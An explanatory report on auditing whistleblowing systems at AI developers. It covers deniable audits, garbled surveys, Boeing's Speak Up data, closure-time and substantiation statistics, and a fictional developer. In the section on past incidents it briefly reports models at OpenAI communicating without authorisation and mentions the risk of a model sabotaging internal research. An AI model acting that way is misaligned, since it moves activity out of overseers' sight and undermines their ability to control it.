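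Suppose the board investigates a team whenever someone there makes a report, and never otherwise. An investigation then proves to the manager that someone reported. He can threaten to retaliate after any investigation, and if the employee believes him and stays silent, he never has to carry out the threat. The board receives no reports either from teams with nothing to report or from teams whose managers have frightened them, so it can learn almost nothing from silence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal (here, the board) who responds too readily to reports shuts down communication.

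The solution is to make an investigation reveal less about whether anyone reported. Imagine 100 teams, of which 10 have a reporter. If the board investigates those 10 and a random 30% of the other 90, it will visit 37 teams, including 27 where nobody reported anything. A manager who punishes staff after every visit will often punish people who stayed silent as he wanted. Retaliation hurts him too, so threatening it becomes less attractive if he has to carry it out even when the threat has worked. The drawback is that the board has to carry out 27 extra investigations.

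In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) study how outside audits can expose whistleblowers, with AI developers as a leading case. An auditor may keep a reporter's name secret and still expose her by arriving a week after her report, if only a few people knew about the problem. Richter and Kusner measure protection with δ, the most that one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. When δ is 0.1, a company that sees every audit decision gains at most 5 percentage points in its chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists.

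The paper proves that simple randomisation performs poorly at that level of protection. Take an auditor with 10 possible targets who sometimes picks one at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. To keep δ at 0.1, she has to miss the most-reported target at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if she always chose at random. The paper's better method adds random noise to a running count of reports for each target and audits the target with the highest noisy count. It works well when one target has far more reports than the others. With only 8 safety reports a year, as at the fictional developer, such a lead would be unusual, and the noise would often determine which target is audited.

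For most auditors, the practical version is to visit randomly chosen teams on an ongoing basis and announce in advance that the selection is random. This gives reporters some cover, though less than Richter and Kusner's guarantee, and provides information about teams that never report.

### Survey answers that people can deny

Researchers have tested the same idea in surveys, and it works there too. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2024), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues ran a phone survey at two factories of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, whose senior managers worried that they knew about only the "tip of the iceberg" of mistreatment. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups, according to *A Safer Monitoring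 Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

Some workers answered the questions directly. For others, the researchers used "hard garbling": the system recorded every "yes" as a "yes" but also changed one in five "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand. A recorded "yes" therefore did not prove that the worker had complained, but the researchers could still work out the share of workers who had:

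**share who answered yes = (share recorded as yes − 0.2) ÷ 0.8**

For example, if the system recorded 28% of answers as "yes", 10% of workers had actually answered "yes". The table shows the results, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Mistreatment by supervisor | Yes, asked directly | Increase with garbling | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 0.4 to 8.7 |
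| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 0.7 to 8.1 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 1.0 to 8.6 |

Reported physical and sexual harassment rose to more than three times the figure from direct questioning. The intervals are wide, but they all exclude zero, and because the researchers assigned the survey methods at random, differences between the groups of workers probably don't explain the increase. Many workers who had been harassed were answering "no" when asked directly, even though the survey was confidential.

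The researchers also tried two gentler methods. In some interviews they spent time building rapport, and in others they did not ask for the names of the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect across the three types of harassment, so a company that removes names from its staff survey may not have dealt with fear.

Nobody knows the true rate of harassment, so some of the extra "yes" answers in the experiment could be mistakes, although interviewers checked that workers understood the system. The researchers never reached about a third of the people they called. A supervisor's slap is also easier to recognize than a weak safety test, and AI researchers have more bargaining power than garment workers. The method would still transfer easily to a developer, which could ask, "In the past year, did you hold back a concern about the safety of a model or product?", and garble the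 answers.

Garbling makes survey estimates less precise. If 10% of the fictional developer's staff had held back a concern, a direct survey of 400 people who all answered honestly would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With garbling, it would be about 5.5 points. That loss of precision is worth accepting if fear is hiding half of the answers, but not if nobody is afraid. An auditor who is unsure whether staff are afraid can copy the experiment by giving each method to a random half of the staff she surveys. A clear gap between the two halves' results would be evidence of fear.

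Results may become harder to interpret if a company repeats the exercise every year. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers could respond to better protection with harsher threats, and that workers could learn to accuse well-behaved managers. Either would change the number of complaints even if conduct stayed the same. They borrow an approach from Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in which the company starts with mild consequences for managers and makes answers deniable enough that people are willing to complain. The company can then increase the consequences while keeping deniability fixed.

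### Boeing's Speak Up programme

In 2019, Boeing set up Speak Up, an internal channel for concerns about safety, quality and compliance. On 5 January 2024, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 Max during an Alaska Airlines flight. At the time, experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, were finishing a review of Boeing's safety culture based on over 250 interviews and seven surveys. The findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* include four of the five explanations.

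- Employees did not understand which reporting system to use, or when.
- People who made reports did not consistently learn the outcome, which is how staff come to think that reporting is useless.
- Managers who decided pay and promotions could also be told to investigate reports from their own staff, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Employees also distrusted Speak Up's anonymity.
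- Employees preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel thought this might work well, but it could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically.

An analyst who had only Speak Up's low numbers from 2023 could not have separated these causes, and neither could Boeing.

Reports rose sharply after the accident. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) says that reports in January and February 2024 were up more than 500% on the same months of 2023, and calls increased reporting "a sign of progress toward a robust reporting culture". SupplyChainBrain (2024) quotes Lisa Fahl, a Boeing vice president, as saying that the two months had matched the whole of 2023 "because we're continually encouraging it". Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts the rise in yearly volume at 220%.

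Boeing published these percentages without the counts, but they allow a rough reconstruction. If we set the 2023 total at 100 reports, or about 8 a month, then January and February 2024 had about 100, or 50 a month. If the 220% increase compares all of 2024 with 2023, the 2024 total was 320, which leaves 220 for the last ten months, or 22 a month. So the monthly rate fell by more than half after February but stayed at over two and a half times its 2023 level.

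The first rush of reports looks like a response to attention. Staff had just seen what a missed defect could do, managers were urging them to report, and distrust of the kind the FAA panel found does not usually disappear in eight weeks. The higher level afterwards is harder to explain. Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* reports that Boeing stopped assigning reports to the reporter's direct manager and began showing reporters the status of their cases. These changes address fear and futility directly, so they may well have helped. But Boeing was also running safety training for more than 160,000 employees and promoting the channel heavily. It could have learned which measure worked by introducing the changes at some factories before others.

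Evidence from outside the company makes Boeing's reading look too generous. Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) reports that the FAA received 126 tips about Boeing from 5 January to the end of May 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. On a yearly basis that is about 28 times as many, a far steeper rise than inside the company. If growing trust in Speak Up had been the main cause of the rise in internal reports, more people should have been content to report internally. Fortune (2024) reported that in August, at an event where Boeing officials were promoting Speak Up, the head of the US crash investigation agency, Jennifer Homendy, said that Boeing had sidelined two employees after the accident and called this "retaliation".

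An AI developer should expect a similar jump in reports after a serious public incident. The board will learn more about trust from report volume a year later than from volume in the first two months.

### Evidence from AI developers

For AI developers, the closest evidence comes from AIWI's interviews and its anonymous survey of insiders. One survey respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

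Both remarks are useful to an auditor. The first suggests that a test of whether staff know about the reporting channel can detect fear as well as ignorance. The second describes punishments that a company would rarely record as retaliation, such as duller projects or fewer invitations to meetings. However, AIWI gives no sample size, dates or breakdown by company, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues.

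Low hotline volume may also reflect a good research culture. On this view, most AI safety concerns are technical disagreements, which a team will settle faster and better by arguing in the open than a compliance officer could. OpenAI's preference for ordinary discussion rests on a similar idea, which may well be right for many teams.

Open debate leaves a written record, so an auditor can check for it. She could read the review documents and main discussion threads for 20 randomly chosen launches. In a healthy culture, she should find objections, replies that address their substance, and some launches that were changed or delayed as a result. She should also check who objected. If every objection came from senior researchers, junior staff may not feel free to disagree. Few hotline reports are reassuring when reviews contain plenty of debate. If a company releasing powerful models has few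 reports and little debate, either the work is going unusually smoothly or people have stopped raising objections.

Even a company with good internal debate needs a hotline, because people debate under their own names. An engineer who thinks her director hid a test result needs a way to report it anonymously.

### Patterns in the reports

The mix of topics is the easiest pattern to check. The fictional developer's 28 other reports show that some staff know about the hotline, though they may not know that it accepts AI safety concerns. The auditor should also check whom the reports are about. If staff complain about colleagues and junior managers but never about a senior leader or a launch decision, fear becomes more likely. Staff who settle their technical disputes in discussion would also send few safety reports to the hotline, so the auditor should check the review documents too.

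The share of reports made anonymously is hard to interpret. The fictional developer's 44% could mean that many reporters are afraid to give their names, or that they trust the company to protect their anonymity. A low share is also ambiguous, because people who distrust the anonymity, as Boeing's employees did, may not report at all. The 44% is also imprecise, because it comes from 16 anonymous reports out of 36, which gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 60%. Comparisons within the company are more useful. If nearly all the reports from one division are anonymous and most of those from other divisions are named, the auditor should find out why.

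Chance alone can leave many teams with no reports. Suppose the 1,500 technical staff work in 30 teams of 50. With 8 safety reports a year, the average is 0.27 per team, and about 23 of the 30 teams would have none even if all were equally willing to report. An absence of reports is more informative in larger groups and over longer periods. A division of 500 people would average 2.7 reports a year and would have none in about 7% of years. Over three years it would average 8, and having none would be very hard to explain by chance. The division's work might still be safer, so the next step is to talk to its staff, ideally as part of the random visits.

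External complaints help to separate fear from health because frightened or frustrated employees sometimes go to a regulator or the press. Most try the company first. AIWI cites a 2021 report to Congress from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of the people who received awards had first raised the matter internally. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel before coming to the media. When an external complaint surfaces, the auditor should therefore search for an earlier internal version. If the log contains one, the company failed to satisfy the employee. If the employee raised it but nobody logged it, the company's records are incomplete. If the employee never raised it internally, they were probably afraid to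 or thought it would be futile. Finding no external complaints is weak reassurance, since regulators often keep them confidential.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts safety allegations directly from workers at nuclear plants and tracks the numbers for each site. An unusually high number from a plant's own workers prompts the NRC to look at whether they feel free to raise concerns with their employer. It calls a workplace "chilled" when employees believe that the company discourages safety concerns or punishes people for raising them. To judge whether a workplace is chilled, NRC inspectors interview staff as well as considering the count. In 2016 the NRC sent a "chilled work environment letter" to the Tennessee Valley Authority about the operations department at the Watts Bar plant. An AI developer's auditor can likewise use report counts to choose where to look, then interview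 staff to find out what is wrong.

### Checking past incidents for earlier warnings

The most direct test is to check whether anyone had reported the problems that the company found by other means. Suppose the fictional developer discovered 12 AI safety incidents over two years through monitoring, customers or outside researchers. The auditor searches the log for reports that described each incident before its discovery, and finds one for 3 of the 12, or 25%. The 95% interval is about 9% to 53% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions in small samples.

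This result counts against the healthy version of the opening example, in which 80% of witnesses report. The share of witnesses who report could be lower than a quarter, because an incident can have several witnesses. If each witness had an 8% chance of reporting, an incident with four witnesses would produce at least one report about 28% of the time, so the finding of 3 out of 12 fits the silent workplace quite well.

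The other nine incidents need interviews. Suppose the auditor learns the following:

| Before the company discovered the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone made a report | 3 |
| Someone told a manager, who did not log it | 2 |
| Someone noticed but thought reporting was useless | 2 |
| Someone noticed but was afraid to report | 1 |
| Nobody noticed | 4 |

Someone noticed the problem in 8 of the 12 cases, so the rate among incidents staff could have reported is 3 in 8 (38%), with an interval of about 14% to 69%. The table also shows that managers' record-keeping is the place to start, because fixing it would have captured two more warnings, while better protection from retaliation would have captured perhaps one.

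The auditor should decide what counts as a warning before searching, because almost any vague complaint can look like one in hindsight. She should also promise that nobody will get into trouble for having stayed silent, or staff will learn to say that they noticed nothing. The test also understates how well a working system performs, because there may be no incident to count when a report leads the company to fix a problem early. She should therefore list those successes alongside the 12 incidents.

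Politicians have begun to ask AI developers a similar question. In a letter of 2 September 2026 about three cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside it had warned of such a risk. The question is reasonable, although an incomplete answer is not evidence that someone gave a warning. A company with a searchable log and a record of objections could answer much of it within days. According to Casar, Anthropic's account dates the earliest incident to April 2026 and its review of test transcripts to 23 July, so a search should cover at least April to July and the period when staff were setting up the tests.

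The letter also describes a case at OpenAI that fits none of the five explanations neatly. An internal team saw models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this. The team may have known about the reporting channel and not been afraid to use it. People can notice something odd without realising it is a safety problem. A developer that finds this in its own back-check needs to give staff clearer examples of what to report.

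## Reading time to closure

If a developer takes months to answer reports, its staff may conclude that reporting is useless. A safety concern can also lose most of its value if the answer comes after the model's launch. Boards therefore like to see a figure for speed. The fictional developer's figure of 24 days is the median for its 30 closed reports only, and it measures just one of the waits that matter to a reporter.

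### Four clocks

Suppose the engineer who doubted the pre-launch safety tests makes a report. Four clocks start on the day the developer receives it.

| Clock | It stops when | Her report |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The handler confirms receipt | Day 1 |
| First substantive update | She learns something about her own case, such as who is reviewing it | Day 20 |
| Decision | The developer decides whether she is right and what to do | Day 45 |
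| Remedy | The developer has made the change and checked it | Day 110 |

Time to closure is the third of four measures. The first, time to acknowledgement, is the easiest to keep short, since an automatic email can be sent within seconds. The second is time to a progress update. An auditor should read a few of these updates, because a message like "we are still looking into this" contains no new information. The fourth, time to remedy, may be missing from the log because the case has usually closed before the remedy begins. In this case, the developer agreed with the engineer on day 45 but kept using the weak tests until day 110.

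Two developers can handle identical cases at the same speed and still publish different closure times if one closes a case when it reaches a decision and the other closes it only after the remedy. An auditor needs to know which event each developer uses.

### Why closed cases give a flattering median

To see what the open cases do to the median, suppose the fictional developer's log contains these times.

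| Reports | Days since receipt |
|---|---|
| 30 closed | 0 (five reports), 4, 7, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 23, 25, 27, 30, 30, 34, 36, 38, 42, 46, 50, 55, 70, 90, 110, 140 |
| 6 open | 60, 80, 100, 120, 150, 200 |

The median time to closure among the closed reports is 24 days, halfway between the 15th and 16th closure times. The equivalent figure for all 36 reports is 30 days, when the 18th report closed and half were therefore closed.

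The gap is only six days here, but the reported median is always too low when hard cases take longer, because they are the ones still open when someone calculates it. It also gives the developer a reason to leave cases open. If the developer settled all six open cases tomorrow, it would look slower, because its reported median would rise from 24 days to 30.

Because four of the eight AI safety concerns are still open, the developer so far knows the time to closure only for the quicker half.

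The general remedy is survival analysis, which medical researchers use because some patients are still alive when a study ends. Its standard tool, the Kaplan-Meier method, includes each open case for as long as it has been followed, so a case that has been open for 80 days contributes to the estimate for the first 80 days only. For each number of days after opening at which any case closed, the analyst takes the cases that were still open and being followed at that point and finds the share that stayed open. Multiplying these shares together up to a given day estimates the proportion of cases still open after that day.

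By day 59, 26 of the 36 reports had closed, leaving 10 (28%) open. From day 60, cases that have not yet closed start to drop out of the calculation, each when the day count passes its current age.

| Day | Open and still followed | Closed that day | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9 | 1 | 28% × 8/9 = 25% |
| 90 | 7 | 1 | 25% × 6/7 = 21% |
| 110 | 5 | 1 | 21% × 4/5 = 17% |
| 140 | 3 | 1 | 17% × 2/3 = 11% |

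This estimate puts the share of reports that take more than 90 days to close at about 21%, compared with 7% (2 out of 30) among closed reports alone. Open cases change this figure much more than they change the median, so an auditor who can ask for only one extra number should ask how many cases run past 90 days.

The method assumes that the open cases will close at the same pace as other cases that reached the same age. This is doubtful when most of the open cases are safety concerns and most of the closed ones are not. The analyst should draw a separate curve for each category if there is enough data, but with only 8 safety concerns, it is better to give the board a list of them with their ages.

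### NAVEX's closure times

NAVEX finds the median closure time at each organisation and then takes the median of those. The result was 28 days in 2025, up from 21 in 2024, and the middle half of organisations ranged from 16 to 51 days. Retaliation cases took 35 days, up from 32. Bribery cases were among the slowest at 68 days.

NAVEX's method counts only closed cases, so its benchmark of 28 days has the same bias as the fictional developer's 24 days, and the two are comparable. Comparing the developer's corrected figure of 30 days with NAVEX's 28 would be unfair to the developer.

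NAVEX suggests several reasons for the rise, while acknowledging that benchmark data cannot identify the cause:

- **Heavier load.** Report volume reached a record, so investigators may have had more to do. But the largest organisations, with 100,000 or more employees, received fewer reports and still became slower.
- **Harder cases.** The median rose in 23 of NAVEX's 24 report types, so a shift towards slow types cannot be the main cause. Cases within each type may still have become more complex.
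- **Added review steps.** Some organisations may now use AI tools to analyse a case and then have a person check the output. NAVEX raises this possibility for the first time and gives no data on it.

A change in how organisations close cases could also have contributed. Same-day closures jumped in 2024 and fell back towards their 2023 level in 2025, which would make closures in 2024 look unusually fast. The effect is probably small, since the median was already 22 days in 2023, before the jump.

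It is also not clear that investigations became slower overall. When NAVEX uses each organisation's mean instead of its median, the typical figure is 42 days in both years. The slowest tenth of organisations had medians above 120 days in 2024 and above 88 days in 2025. Ordinary cases took longer, but very long ones seem to have become rarer or shorter. A developer whose median has risen by a week should look at its mean and its oldest open cases before telling the board that investigations are slowing down.

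Location matters more than any of these changes. A press release on Mondaq, a legal news site, lists NAVEX's 2024 medians as 19 days for organisations based in North America, 56 in Asia Pacific and 69 in Europe. It cautions that the regions may not be directly comparable because the types of report differ. A London developer with a median of 50 days would look slow compared with the global figure but fairly quick compared with the European one.

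The median time to closure in NAVEX's "Product Quality and Safety" category varies too much to serve as a benchmark for AI safety concerns. It went from 18 days in 2022 to 42, then 20, then 36.

### Deadlines at AI developers

If a developer has set its own deadlines, they are a better test of its closure times than a benchmark. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), companies chose from six levels of commitment, from no timelines to a full set. At the highest level, the company commits to acknowledging a report within 7 days, giving updates within 30 and reaching a final outcome within 90, and reporters may go to the board or to regulators if it misses a deadline. The institute published the answers in November 2025, and some are already out of date.

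| Developer | Answer in November 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No timelines | Deadlines for misconduct reports, from January 2026 |
| xAI | No timelines | Did not answer the institute's 2026 survey |
| Google DeepMind | Full set, with escalation to the board and regulators | Answered the 2026 survey |
| Anthropic | Left blank | Promises to act "promptly" in its reporting policy |
| Z.ai | Skipped the whistleblowing questions | Answered the 2026 survey |

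Anthropic left the question blank but may still have had timelines, because the institute told companies they could skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient. Google DeepMind's answer is the strongest, but outsiders cannot check it against a policy because, according to AIWI, the company had not published one as of January 2026. The institute published a newer round in July 2026, which is worth checking before quoting these answers.

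OpenAI now aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It also promises an update within 30 days, "absent extenuating circumstances". AIWI welcomed these timelines because the 2024 policy had made feedback entirely discretionary. But it noted that OpenAI had not committed to the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports.

Both deadlines appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI says its compliance team will help ensure "timely consideration" and tell the reporter when the review has ended, but it gives no number of days. So its answer of November 2025 still seems to hold for the reports that matter most to outsiders. There is a case for setting no deadline for the decision, because a hard technical question may need new experiments and a deadline could produce a hasty answer. But this doesn't explain why a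 researcher who raises a safety concern should wait longer for an acknowledgement than a colleague who reports a false expense claim.

An auditor can't test a word like "promptly" until the developer defines it as a number of days. Once there is a deadline, the auditor should count every report whose deadline has passed, including those that nobody has answered. The fictional developer closed 19 of its 36 reports by day 30. If it had a 30-day rule for updates, the auditor should find updates in the files of the other 17.

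### Whether the answer came before the launch

For most workplace complaints, time to closure can be interpreted on its own. For an AI safety concern, its meaning also depends on what the developer did while the concern was open. Suppose an engineer's concern about a model is closed on day 45. If the model launched on day 60, the developer had time to rerun the tests before launch, but if it launched on day 30, the developer took the risk before it had finished assessing it.

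The most useful speed figure for safety concerns is therefore:

**share decided in time = concerns decided before the launch or training decision at stake ÷ concerns for which that launch or training decision has already happened**

Suppose that, of the fictional developer's 8 safety concerns, one was not about any particular launch or training run and another is about a launch still to come. For the remaining six, the case log and the launch calendar show the following:

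| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Developer decided the case before the launch or training run | 2 |
| Developer decided the case afterwards | 1 |
| Launch or training run went ahead, and the case is still open | 3 |

Two of the six concerns (33%) were decided in time, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 10% to 70%. The percentage is too imprecise to compare with anything, but the count is alarming by itself because the developer went ahead four times while a safety concern about the decision was still unanswered. A board could read all four files in an afternoon.

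To calculate this figure, the handler has to ask at intake which decision the concern is about and when that decision is due, because few reporters will volunteer the date. The handler should also record how much notice the report gave, since a concern raised the evening before a launch tests the system differently from one raised six weeks before. The developer can still answer a late report in time by postponing the launch.

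Closure dates are often better compared with a model's internal release than with its public launch. Staff may have been using the model widely for weeks before the launch, and some risks, such as the model sabotaging internal research, begin with that use, so a concern about them would need an answer before the internal release. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that outside safety tests of its model had finished only after broad internal deployment.

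A case's closing date may also differ from the date anyone answers the concern. When staff escalate a safety concern at OpenAI, the stated goal is to determine whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information. The review can end by finding that the decision "is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement". That is a sensible check on process, but the case could then close before anyone has settled whether the model is safe. For such cases, the auditor should look for the date of the decision and for evidence that the people who made it had read the concern.

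### When fast closure is a bad sign

Speed targets give handlers a reason to close cases without resolving them. Five of the fictional developer's reports closed on the day they arrived. Same-day closure is appropriate for some reports, such as a question with a simple answer. But a handler may also have dismissed a vague report without asking the reporter for details, merged a report into an older case that is still open, or referred it to another team and marked it closed.

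Referrals make some closure times in the benchmark data misleadingly short. NAVEX warns that a case closed on the day it was reported "all too often" remains under investigation in another department. At an AI developer, the compliance team might pass a safety concern to the research team that built the model and close its own file that day. The closure time would be zero days, even if the researchers took months to reply or never did.

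Suppose the auditor finds that all five same-day closures were referrals, and that the other teams settled each of them on day 40. Correcting the dates raises the median of the closed reports from 24 days to 35. When she also includes the six open cases, she finds that it took until day 40 for half of the reports to close. The original figure was 16 days too low, although every date in the log accurately recorded when someone had pressed "close".

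The auditor should also check reopened cases. If a handler dismisses a report on day 2 and reopens it on day 60, the clock should run from the original receipt, or the log will show two quick cases instead of one slow one. The auditor should also search for new reports on the same subject, since a dissatisfied reporter may write in again. Few reopened cases are reassuring only if reporters can challenge a closure. AIWI found no information about appeals in OpenAI's policy, so few reopened cases at OpenAI could mean that reporters were satisfied or that they did not know they could object.

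The surest check is to read the files. With 30 closed cases, the auditor can read them all. At a larger developer, she should read every closed safety concern and a random sample of the fastest closures in other categories. Each file should show that someone looked at the evidence, contacted the reporter where possible and gave a reason that addresses the concern. For a merged report, she should find the older case it was merged into and use that case's closing date. If she samples 20 fast closures and finds nothing wrong, up to about 16% of all fast closures could still be bad, so the sample rules out widespread premature closure but not occasional cases.

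## Reading substantiation rates

The fictional developer upheld 12 of its 30 closed reports, which gives a substantiation rate of 40%:

**substantiation rate = reports found wholly or partly true ÷ closed reports with a determination × 100**

With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval is wide, at about 25% to 58%. Other denominators give different rates from the same files.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
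|---|---|---|
| Closed reports with a determination | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| All reports received | 12 ÷ 36 | 33% |
| All reports received, if the developer later upholds all six open cases | 18 ÷ 36 | 50% |
| Closed reports, if handlers recode six rejected ones as "insufficient information" | 12 ÷ 24 | 50% |

The 33% rate counts the six open cases as unsubstantiated. Once the developer decides them, the rate will be between 33% and 50%. The last row matters because NAVEX excludes reports closed for "insufficient information". A developer that follows this method could raise its rate ten points by moving six weak cases into that category.

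For AI safety concerns, the substantiation rate is 1 out of 4, or 25%, with an interval of about 5% to 70%. The developer could be rejecting nearly every safety concern or upholding most of them. The rate for the other 26 closed reports is higher, at 42%, but four safety reports are too few to support any conclusion. An auditor should read the four files instead.

### NAVEX's rates

The median organisation in NAVEX's data upheld 44% of its reports in 2025, down from a record 46% in 2024.

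| Reports in 2025 | Median substantiation rate |
|---|---|
| All | 44% |
| Workplace conduct | 39% |
| Named | 50% |
| Anonymous | 34% |
| Hotline | 33% |
| Web | 39% |
| Other channels, such as managers and email | 60% |

Substantiation rates ranged from 28% to 62% across the middle half of organisations, and from 8% to 83% across the middle 80%. Some of this spread is due to chance, since an organisation needs only 10 reports to be included in the data. If every organisation had 10 determinations and the same underlying rate of 44%, the rates for the middle half would still range from 30% to 50%.

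The fictional developer logs only hotline and web reports, so its 40% is more fairly compared with 33% and 39% than with the overall median, which includes the other channels. All of these figures except the 60% are within the developer's interval anyway.

The median substantiation rate for workplace conduct complaints has stayed between 38% and 40% for five years. These complaints are so common that moving them to a separate HR system may raise a developer's overall rate, even if the developer investigates everything as before.

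Anonymous reports may have a lower substantiation rate because they are weaker or because they are harder to investigate. Handlers often have questions, but in the median organisation anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up on only 31% of their reports. Anonymity can't fully explain differences in substantiation rates, though, because web reports are more often anonymous than hotline calls (71% compared with 50%), yet organisations uphold a larger share of them.

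Rates also differ widely by subject, from 16% for retaliation claims to 83% for imminent threats. "Product Quality and Safety", the NAVEX category closest to AI safety concerns, had a rate of 69%, up from 46% in 2022. Comparing the developer's 25% with this figure could mislead, because an investigator can often inspect a faulty product, while the danger posed by a model may be a matter of judgement. NAVEX also pools all reports to calculate these subject rates, so a few large organisations could heavily influence them.

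Technology companies have occasionally released their own figures. In 2018, GeekWire reported on a Microsoft memo to staff that listed 83 sexual harassment complaints among the company's 65,000 US employees in the previous fiscal year. Microsoft found half of them "supported in part or in full". Because the memo included both the count and the rate, readers can work out the 95% confidence interval, about 39% to 61%. The rate is also easier to interpret than one for a mixture of subjects because it covers a single, familiar kind of complaint.

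### What moves the rate besides the truth

The standard of proof alone can change the rate a lot. Suppose that, after investigation, the fictional developer's 30 closed cases looked like this:

| Strength of the evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Allegation almost certainly true | 8 |
| Probably true | 4 |
| Possibly true, but less likely than not | 5 |
| Probably false | 13 |

Of the same 30 cases, an investigator would uphold 12 (40%) if the standard of proof were "more likely than not", 8 (27%) if it were near certainty, and 17 (57%) if it were some credible support. An auditor should ask for the standard in writing and ask whether it is the same for senior and junior researchers.

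Counting partly confirmed reports as substantiated also raises the rate. Suppose an engineer alleges that her director hid a test result and that nobody took minutes at the launch review. If the investigator confirms only the missing minutes, the report still counts as substantiated. An auditor should check how many of the 12 substantiated reports had their main allegation confirmed.

Substantiation rates also differ between firsthand reports and secondhand ones, in which the reporter passes on what someone else experienced. In *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Stubben and Welch analyzed more than two million reports from NAVEX customers and found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports. They suggested that few people file a petty complaint on someone else's behalf, and that people with firsthand knowledge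 may keep quiet about serious matters because they were involved themselves.

Later experiments suggest that managers' own assumptions contribute to the gap. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) found that managers considered firsthand reports less credible because they suspected the employee of self-interest. They gave secondhand reports more credit because they assumed that people pass on only legitimate concerns. According to Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), managers claimed to find firsthand reports more credible. That article puts the gap much higher than 47.7%, with secondhand reports "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated.

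Both explanations could be true, and the second is worrying for an AI developer. The engineer who ran a safety test knows most about its flaws, but she may also have a grievance about her deadline or her manager. An investigator who dismisses her true report because of that grievance will lower the substantiation rate.

An auditor can compare investigators' substantiation rates, but small numbers limit the comparison. If one investigator upheld 8 of 15 cases (53%) and another upheld 4 of 15 (27%), the gap could easily be due to chance or to differences in the kinds of cases they handled. Randomly assigning similar cases to investigators would remove the problem of different kinds of cases.

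Vague reports can lower or raise the substantiation rate, depending on how handlers classify them. If handlers investigate them briefly and mark them "unsubstantiated", the rate falls. If handlers turn them away at intake or close them for insufficient information, the reports drop out of the denominator and the rate rises. The auditor should ask how many reports are in each group and check whether anyone asked the reporters for more detail.

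### How fear can raise the rate

NAVEX describes a high substantiation rate as a sign of well-informed staff, good reports and effective investigations. Fear can also produce a high rate, because frightened people report only what they can prove.

Suppose 100 people at a developer each have a different concern. Twenty of them have documents, and 18 of those 20 are right. The other 80 have only a suspicion, and 24 of them are right. So there are 42 real problems. The table compares a fearful company with a trusted one, assuming for now that investigators always reach the correct answer.

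| | Fearful company | Trusted company |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from people with documents | 10, of which 9 true | 20, of which 18 true |
| Reports based on suspicion | 0 | 60, of which 18 true |
| Substantiation rate | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% | 36 ÷ 80 = 45% |
| Real problems nobody reported | 33 of 42 | 6 of 42 |

The fearful company has twice the substantiation rate but learns of a quarter as many real problems. It probably also learns of them later, since people often suspect a problem before they can document it. The trusted company's rate could be even lower, because true suspicions are hard to confirm. If its investigators could confirm only half of those suspicions, they would uphold 27 of the 80 reports, or 34%.

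Evidence from known whistleblowers makes the fearful column plausible. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80% of its cases. These people spoke up anyway, so the study can't show how many others stayed silent. The whistleblowers also differ from ordinary hotline users. Only 13% reported anonymously, compared with a median of 55% in NAVEX's data.

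To tell the two situations apart, an auditor should look at the number of upheld reports as well as the rate. The fictional developer upheld 12 reports, or 0.3 per 100 employees.

| Rate | Number upheld | Explanations to test |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | More people are reporting on weaker evidence |
| Falls | Flat or falls | Stricter investigators, or more reports without substance |
| Rises | Falls | People with weaker evidence have gone quiet, or handlers turn more reports away |
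| Rises | Rises | More misconduct, or better investigations |

Suppose that next year the developer decides 60 reports and upholds 18 of them. The number of confirmed problems would rise by half, but its substantiation rate would fall from 40% to 30%, which a board might take as bad news. Both changes would be consistent with growing trust, though they are also small enough to be due to chance.

Greater trust also has a downside. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on legal protection for people who report misconduct. When protection was easy to obtain because it depended on the reporter's belief, participants made more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less incentive to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Stricter protection, based on facts, reduced these side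 effects.

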